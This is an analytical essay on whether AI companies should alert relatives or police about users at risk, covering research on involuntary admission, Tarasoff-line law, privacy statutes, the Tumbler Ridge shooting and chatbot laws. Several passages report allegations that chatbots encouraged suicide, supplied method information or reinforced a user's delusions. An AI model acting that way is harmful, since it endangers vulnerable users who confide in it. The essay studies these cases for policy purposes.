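The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes five other reports to police that began in conversations with Claude or with customer support. Anthropic's own security staff doubted some of them. In July a user wrote that they would bring explosives to the company's office that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number, although the user had written that they were not in crisis. Anthropic went to the police the next day, which would have been too late to stop a real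 attack.

In the San Francisco cases Anthropic was also the target, so it had a reason to report that it wouldn't have if a user were a danger only to herself. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects AI companies to report too many people, knowing that some "shouldn't be targeted at all", because they could be liable if they stay silent and a crime follows. If companies come to fear lawsuits over suicides in the same way, users who describe a suicide plan may start to get the Florida response, even though they don't pose the danger to others that justified it.

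### Involuntary admission

The suicide rate is very high in the first three months after people leave psychiatric hospitals. This alone is not an argument against admission, because hospitals admit the people at greatest risk, and many of them might have died sooner if they had not been admitted.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy, avoids this problem by using disagreement among doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When somebody asks for a person to be held, a doctor examines that person and decides whether to admit them against their will, at first for up to five days. Some doctors admit many more people than others, and which one a patient sees depends largely on who is on shift. Doctors who admit more people therefore see similar patients to those who admit fewer, so the researchers could compare what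 happened to the two groups of patients.

Imagine that strict doctors admit 8,500 of 10,000 patients and lenient doctors admit 6,500 of another 10,000 just like them. Within three months, 180 of the strict doctors' patients have died by suicide or overdose, and 160 of the lenient doctors' patients. The effect of admission is

effect = (death rate with strict doctors − death rate with lenient doctors) / (admission rate with strict doctors − admission rate with lenient doctors)

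which here is (1.8% − 1.6%) / (85% − 65%), or one percentage point. The 6,500 whom both kinds of doctor would admit cancel out, and so do the 1,500 whom neither would. What remains is the effect on the 2,000 whose admission depended on the doctor.

For patients like those 2,000, Emanuel and her colleagues found that admission nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, from about 1% to about 2%. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime, from about 3% to about 6%. They found signs that admission had disrupted people's housing and earnings, which could explain part of the harm and seems to support Michael Cholbi's worry about lost jobs.

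The method assumes that strict doctors affect their patients only by admitting more of them. If these doctors are also more brusque or prescribe differently, the estimate would include the effects of those differences. The estimate is also imprecise because deaths are rare, and it comes from one county. I would still put more weight on it than on any simple comparison of admitted and discharged patients.

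The study's finding does not apply to people whom every doctor would admit. A locked ward may well save someone who is in the middle of an attempt or too psychotic to keep herself fed, and the study provides no evidence against that. But a company that reports when in doubt will mostly add borderline cases. Sophie Rottenberg could easily have been one of them in early November, when she planned to kill herself within weeks but did not want to go through with it. Contacting her parents or therapist might have helped, but it is much less clear that an involuntary admission would have.

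### After a report of missed medicine

Even a seemingly mild step, such as messaging a relative, can lead to the most severe kind of escalation. If Ruth's assistant told her sister that Ruth had stopped her antipsychotic, the sister could ask for an involuntary examination. Police would drive Ruth to a doctor, who would probably send her home because she is calm and has sensible reasons for stopping, though a strict doctor might keep her.

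By default, the assistant should take no action outside the conversation when someone misses a medicine. After asking Ruth about her decision and explaining the risk, it could offer to draft a note to her prescriber that she can send or delete. If she wants more support, the Nairobi tuberculosis trial suggests that a call from someone who has taken the same treatment could help. If she has made an arrangement like Nadia's, the assistant should follow it. Involving the police would not help, even when the drug is an antipsychotic.

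Stopping a medicine that is dangerous to stop calls for the same response, but faster. A user with type 1 diabetes who has stopped insulin needs medical care that day, and the assistant should tell her so and help her get it. If her messages become confused, she may no longer be able to arrange care herself, and her case is then like that of someone with a plan to die tonight. She needs an ambulance, because confusion after stopping insulin can mean that acids have built up dangerously in her blood. A hospital can treat this with insulin and fluids, which is a clearer remedy than most psychiatric emergencies have.

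### What companies would have to publish

The number of alerts a company sends can't show whether they help. Neither can a story about a user whose brother arrived in time, because the company would never hear about the user whose brother made things worse. To judge an alert, outsiders would need at least:

- the number of people flagged, confirmed by reviewers and reported to someone, with separate figures for contacts, parents, crisis services and police
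- the time from the user's message to the moment when a person actually reached them
- what that person did, including calling the police
- arrests, injuries, involuntary admissions, evictions and lost jobs in the next three months
- suicide attempts and deaths over at least a year
- what users thought of the alert a month later, and whether they would confide in the assistant again

The company wouldn't know most of what happens after an alarm unless it asked. It could get users' consent when they set up a contact, then have an outside team interview those users and check hospital and death records. People who stop answering would matter most, since a user who has lost her flat or no longer trusts the company is unlikely to fill in a survey.

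These figures would also need a comparison group, which a company can create without withholding an alert from anybody. Half of the contacts, chosen at random, could get the current short message, and the other half could get the same message and a call from a trained counselor. If 5% of flagged users attempted suicide within six months under the current system and the call cut that to 3.5%, the trial would need about 2,800 flagged users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI hasn't said how many notices it has sent to trusted contacts, so nobody outside the company can estimate how long it would take to enroll that many users.

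## What the law requires of therapists and of AI companies

Most arguments that an AI company should have told someone about a user start from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, was fixated on Tatiana Tarasoff, who had turned him down. In August 1969 he told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university hospital, that he would kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her.

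Moore decided that Poddar needed to be confined and told the campus police, first by phone and then by letter. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and ordered staff not to have Poddar detained. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar stopped therapy, and in October he killed her.

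In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled in the parents' case that the therapists had a duty to warn. After protests from psychiatrists, it reheard the case and in 1976 replaced the duty to warn with a duty to protect. Therapists who conclude that a patient poses a serious threat to another person, or who should conclude it by the standards of their profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police, but hospitalizing the patient might also be enough. The parties settled before a trial could decide whether Moore and his colleagues had been negligent.

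American law doesn't generally require people to control or report one another. A customer who overhears a murder threat in a bar, for example, has no duty to report it. *Tarasoff* applied an exception for people in a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that treating Poddar created such a relationship. The police had heard about the threat and questioned Poddar, but they owed Tatiana no duty because they had no special relationship with either of them. An AI company therefore doesn't acquire a duty merely by knowing something alarming.

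On confidentiality, the majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice William Clark dissented, predicting that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more people would die as a result. Griffin Edwards tried to test that prediction in his homicide study.

### Who has to be in danger

According to Lior, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit them to, and four have no rule. Ten of the states that recognize the duty base it on court rulings rather than statutes.

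California put its rule into a statute in 1985 and since 2013 has called it simply a duty to protect. The statute is narrower than the 1976 ruling because it makes a therapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police has met the duty, so warning them is still the surest way to fulfil it.

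Courts disagree about whether a threat against no one in particular creates a duty to potential victims. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that if released he would kill a child in his neighborhood. The county released him without telling anyone there, and within a day he killed a boy who lived a few doors away. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no particular child and a warning to the whole neighborhood would have done little good. But Washington's highest court ruled in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) that a psychiatrist's duty could extend to anyone the patient foreseeably endangered, even if the patient had not named them.

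Threats typed to a chatbot often name no specific victim, as in *Thompson*. For example, a user may write about shooting people at a school. Under California's statute, even a licensed therapist might have no duty to report such a threat.

### When the danger is to the patient

California courts declined to extend the duty to warn to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a psychiatrist had noted that his patient Tammy Bellah was suicidal but hadn't told her parents, who sued after she died. The court ruled that *Tarasoff* required therapists to break a confidence only to prevent violence to others. It accepted that a psychiatrist could still be liable for treating a suicidal patient carelessly, but the Bellahs had sued too late.

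Under that rule, a California therapist who knew what Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT would have had to take reasonable steps to keep her safe, perhaps by seeing her more often or arranging hospital care. The therapist could have called her parents, but the rule would not have required it.

People who counsel without a licence owe even less. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who had already attempted suicide, told two pastors at his church that he was sorry he had survived. They told nobody, apparently assuming that the hospital staff knew. He died soon after leaving the hospital. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counsel and would have no clear limit.

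OpenAI could reasonably rely on *Nally*. If pastors who sat at a man's bedside had no duty to make a referral, it is hard to see why a software company should. But the judges were worried about scaring off helpers, and that concern is much weaker for a company that earns money from the conversations and already scans them for suicidal intent than for a volunteer who might give up counseling.

Courts have been more willing to protect children. In *Eisel v. Board of Education of Montgomery County* (1991), school counselors in Maryland heard from classmates that 13-year-old Nicole Eisel wanted to kill herself. She denied it, and they didn't tell her father. After her death, Maryland's highest court ruled that school counselors must use reasonable means to prevent a suicide when they know of a pupil's intent, and that these means can include warning a parent. The court considered a phone call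 a very small burden compared with a child's life. The ruling concerned schools, but it is the closest legal support for the alerts that OpenAI and Meta send to parents.

### Stopping a medicine

No American law seems to require anyone to report an adult merely for stopping a medicine, apart from a few special cases. California requires doctors to tell the local health officer when a patient with active tuberculosis stops treatment. Under New York's law on court-ordered outpatient treatment, if a patient refuses to comply, a doctor can have them taken to a hospital for up to 72 hours of examination, though the refusal alone isn't grounds for commitment.

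The rules also differ when the medicine is someone else's. A mother who stops giving her son his insulin may be neglecting him, and doctors and teachers must report suspected neglect. Some states, including Texas, require everyone to report it, which could include a human reviewer who reads her messages.

Ruth fits none of these cases. Her psychiatrist has no duty to report her and neither does the company behind her assistant.

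### What the law allows a company to disclose

A company may be free to alert others that a user is in danger even if it has no duty to. In the United States, doctors, hospitals and health insurers must follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It lets them disclose information without the patient's consent if they believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety, including the patient's own. They must disclose it to someone reasonably able to prevent the harm. HIPAA also lets them talk to a relative involved in the patient's care if the patient agrees, or if she is too ill to decide and telling the relative is in her best interests.

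If Ruth understands the risk and asks her psychiatrist not to tell her sister, he must normally keep quiet, since a relapse that may come in the spring isn't an imminent threat.

Most chatbots fall outside HIPAA because their makers do not provide care or insurance. HIPAA protects the records Ruth's hospital holds, but usually not the copies she puts into a consumer app. It does cover a chatbot that a hospital offers to its own patients, because the vendor handles the data for the hospital. The consumer app's maker may therefore be legally freer than her psychiatrist to tell her sister. It still has to follow state privacy laws, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against it if it breaks its own privacy promises.

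Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, limits when providers of email and similar services may disclose the contents of messages. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to anyone, a provider may disclose the relevant messages without a warrant, but only to government bodies. A provider could use this exception to share Sophie's messages with the police, but would need another legal ground, such as her consent, to send them to her mother. Where the Act applies, it therefore makes involving the police, the harshest kind of escalation, easier to justify than involving her mother, one of the gentlest. Users who set up a trusted contact give their consent in advance, which avoids the problem.

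It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, because they don't carry messages from one person to another. OpenAI relied on it to try to keep a mass shooter's conversations sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that OpenAI couldn't itself consent to disclosure (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). If other judges agree, companies will be freer to alert relatives, and users will lose a protection they may have assumed they had.

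Canada's federal privacy law is better suited to emergencies. A company may disclose personal information without consent to anyone who needs it because of a threat to someone's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must promptly tell them in writing about the disclosure.

European data protection law is much stricter about health data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing such data unless an exception applies, and the European Court of Justice interprets the category broadly. In 2024 it held that even a customer's online pharmacy order for non-prescription medicines was health data. A note that a user has stopped her antipsychotic would clearly qualify, and a classifier's guess that she is suicidal very probably would too.

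A company can rely on explicit consent. It can also act to protect someone's vital interests, but for health data only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That exception might cover a user who has stopped insulin and is too confused to answer, but it would be hard to use for a lucid adult who has refused consent. National laws can add exceptions, as Britain's does for safeguarding adults who can't protect themselves. The rules affect detection as well as disclosure. When Facebook introduced software in 2017 to find suicidal posts, it left out the European Union, apparently because of them.

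### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother, her younger brother, five students and an educational assistant in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees looked at the posts. The company banned the account without telling the police. She opened another account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police released her name.

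The decision depended on OpenAI's threshold for calling the police. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Futurism that it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's policy chief O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers in June 2025 had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

The letter also describes looser criteria. Reviewers now recognize that a user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing in ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioral experts help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria. The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. In April, OpenAI replaced "may refer" with its present commitment to notify the police.

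The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June, since it came almost eight months later. Requiring an imminent threat is sensible for forced entry into a home, but it is a poor test for whether a trained person should find out more. The new criteria will flag more people like Van Rootselaar, and also more people who would never have hurt anyone. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI did not break down its police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many would have fallen below the old threshold.

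*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts 38 cases in the federal court in San Francisco. Families filed seven in April, people present at the shooting filed thirty on September 2, and the province and the local school board filed theirs on September 21. The September 2 complaints accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province wants OpenAI to repay what the shooting cost the public, including policing, health care and a replacement school.

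British Columbia's complaint relies on *Tarasoff* for its leading claim, that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. It alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province as arguing, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." No court has tested these allegations. *Tarasoff* is a reason for caution about the claim that a call could have prevented the tragedy, because Moore did call the police, who met Poddar and let him go.

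Another of the province's claims, negligent undertaking, may be easier to win. Under this doctrine, someone who takes on a protective task they had no duty to perform can be liable for doing it carelessly. The province alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did it badly. The province wouldn't need to compare OpenAI to a therapist, but it would probably have to show that somebody relied on the promise or that OpenAI's conduct made the danger worse. If the claim succeeds, other companies may promise less.

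In a motion made public on December 7, OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a readily identifiable person. It also argues that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After several cautious replies, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

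Those numbers are evidence against the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's product assisted her, but they are a much weaker defense on whether it should have warned someone. Five hundred suggestions that she get help are strong evidence that suggestions weren't working for her, and her stated plan to switch to another chatbot shows that a company can do little to protect the public just by making its own chatbot more careful.

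OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia because most witnesses and records are there. The province replies that OpenAI made its decision in the United States. The choice of location could affect the result, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. They also allow therapists to break a confidence to prevent serious harm but have not clearly adopted a duty like California's. Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

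Judge Corley's December 3 order decided only what the public may read. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she rejected a blanket seal but allowed narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. Whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty is still undecided.

### The suits over suicide and other killings

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and gave him information about how to carry it out. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. Among other things, they asked the court to order alerts to parents when minors express suicidal thoughts.

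OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case* summarizes the company's November 2025 answer, which cites more than 100 prompts for him to seek crisis help, earlier risk factors and his alleged misuse of the product. OpenAI also invokes Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Applying that law to text written by the company's own model would stretch it considerably.

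Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that plaintiffs in such cases mostly rely on product liability and ordinary negligence. Courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, and the families will have to show that the chatbot was a substantial cause of the death. But a court that accepted these theories wouldn't need *Tarasoff*, because the company would be liable for what its product did, not for failing to report what it learned. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son go ahead on similar theories. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

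*Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, more directly raises the question of reporting. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini acted as his son's romantic partner and encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it, even after Jonathan uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying.

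Lior thinks Google had ample warning. If the allegation is true, 38 flags were reason enough for a person to look at the account, but how alarming they were depends on how many other accounts had as many. If Google's system flags every mention of knives or sex, thousands of harmless users may reach 38 in five weeks. If only a handful did, it is much harder to explain why nobody acted. Google has those figures, and a court would learn more from them than from the number 38 alone.

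Two more suits concern killings. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known of the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The other suit was brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. A judge let the estate's case continue in April 2026, but The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling was about whether the case could run alongside a similar suit in state court.

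A court that wanted to extend *Tarasoff* might find it easier to do so in the suicide cases. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities have a special relationship with their students and must protect them from foreseeable violence in class, partly because students depend on the university and it controls the setting. An isolated user may depend on an assistant in a similar way, and the company controls what the assistant does. At Tumbler Ridge, by contrast, OpenAI had no dealings with the victims and controlled only Van Rootselaar's account. But *Bellah* weighs against such an extension, because the court there rejected a duty to warn relatives even though the special relationship was beyond doubt.

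### What the chatbot laws require

Legislatures have moved faster than the courts, but they have mostly required AI companies to offer help within the conversation. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. The table compares them with two bills that go further.

| Law or bill | What the company must do about suicidal users | Must it tell anyone else? |
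|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Keep a protocol for detecting suicidal expressions and refer users to crisis services | No |
| California's SB 243 | Keep and publish a protocol, refer users to crisis services, and report yearly totals to the state from July 2027 | No |
| California's AB 1988 (April 2026 version) | Show a warning and the 988 line, then pause the chat for human review if the user expresses a crisis again | No, but its policy may allow it |
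| The CHAT Act, a federal bill of 2025 | Monitor companion chatbots for suicidal thoughts and show crisis resources | Yes, a minor's parent |

Under SB 243, companies will have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. These will be the first such figures that companies have to produce, but they won't show what happened to the users. The law also lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company that has no protocol risks being sued. A company can comply by having a protocol, even if it never calls anyone.

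Both laws cover "companion" chatbots, but it is unclear which products that includes. California's definition includes systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service. ChatGPT and Claude could well meet this definition, though most people use them for practical tasks. The other state laws passed since then also require detection and referral. None of these laws requires companies to notice that a user has stopped taking a medicine.

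Illinois took another approach in 2025 by banning companies from offering therapy through AI. Because a company there can hardly claim to be a therapist, it is harder to argue that it should have a therapist's duties.

Canada has no equivalent law in force for chatbots. British Columbia's attorney general has asked federal ministers to amend the Criminal Code so that people can be held responsible for what AI does, and Van Dort wants a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that governments should instead make companies disclose more about how they handle such cases. These disclosures could show whether reporting works before anyone makes it compulsory.

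### Should AI companies have a narrow duty?

Lior proposes a duty to protect that covers only conversations that a company's automated systems have flagged as dangerous. This would give companies a reason to make all other conversations inaccessible to staff. When a conversation is flagged, the company might restrict the account, call the police or notify an emergency contact, depending on the case. Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, where whom to tell would depend on the user's age and circumstances. An advantage of the proposal is that a court could decide whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew, which is a familiar question, without deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

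Lior argues in part that a disclosure duty would conflict less with AI companies' confidentiality obligations, because they owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. That is true under current law, and it makes such a duty easier to impose. But Sophie told ChatGPT things she hid from her therapist, and for someone like her, losing trust could do just as much harm whether or not a statute protects that trust.

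Lior takes the problem of false positives seriously. Base rates alone mean that most automated flags will be wrong, and a legal duty could make companies less careful about them. Suppose a company loses L if it stays silent and someone dies, and c if it reports a harmless person. If it considers only its own money, it will report whenever the chance of a death, p, satisfies

p > c / (L + c)

With L at $10 million and c at $200 for staff time, the company would report anyone with more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing someone. If it also had to pay $20,000 for the harm caused by a mistaken report, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 500. These amounts are invented, but the gap between the thresholds is real, because most of the harm of a false report falls on the user. A law that protected every good-faith report from lawsuits, as reporting laws often do, would keep c low and encourage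 the company to report almost anyone. Any immunity should therefore exclude careless reports.

The lack of an identifiable victim is a problem mainly for a duty to warn. Nobody could have phoned every family in Tumbler Ridge, and a warning to the whole town would have frightened people without telling them what to do. But a company can tell the police about a threat to a school without knowing which pupil is in danger. A duty limited to threats against an identifiable person or group would cover that case and exclude users who are merely angry at the world. When a user is at risk of suicide, the company knows who is in danger, but telling someone else would break that user's confidence.

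I think the most serious objection to a duty based on knowledge is that companies could escape it by learning less. For example, federal law requires a service to report images of child sexual abuse that it knows of, but not to search for them. In 2023 Facebook made about 17.8 million reports and Apple made 267. The two offer different services, and Apple defends its restraint on privacy grounds, but the contrast shows how much the number of reports can depend on how hard a company looks. Reporting these images is also simpler than acting on signs of a mental health crisis, because possessing them is already a crime and nobody has to predict what the user will do.

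Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness. They might, but a judge would find it hard to distinguish a company that avoids bad news from one that encrypts conversations because its users want privacy. Requiring companies to search for threats would remove the incentive to avoid learning about them, but it would also force companies to scan every user's conversations. In the United States, such a requirement could turn the company into an agent of the government, which would let defendants challenge the searches under the Fourth Amendment.

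New York and California have already removed much of the incentive for companion services to avoid learning that a user is suicidal, because both states require these services to have a way of detecting or responding to suicidal users. Neither law has a similar requirement for threats to other people, where *Tarasoff* gives companies the most reason to worry about what they find.
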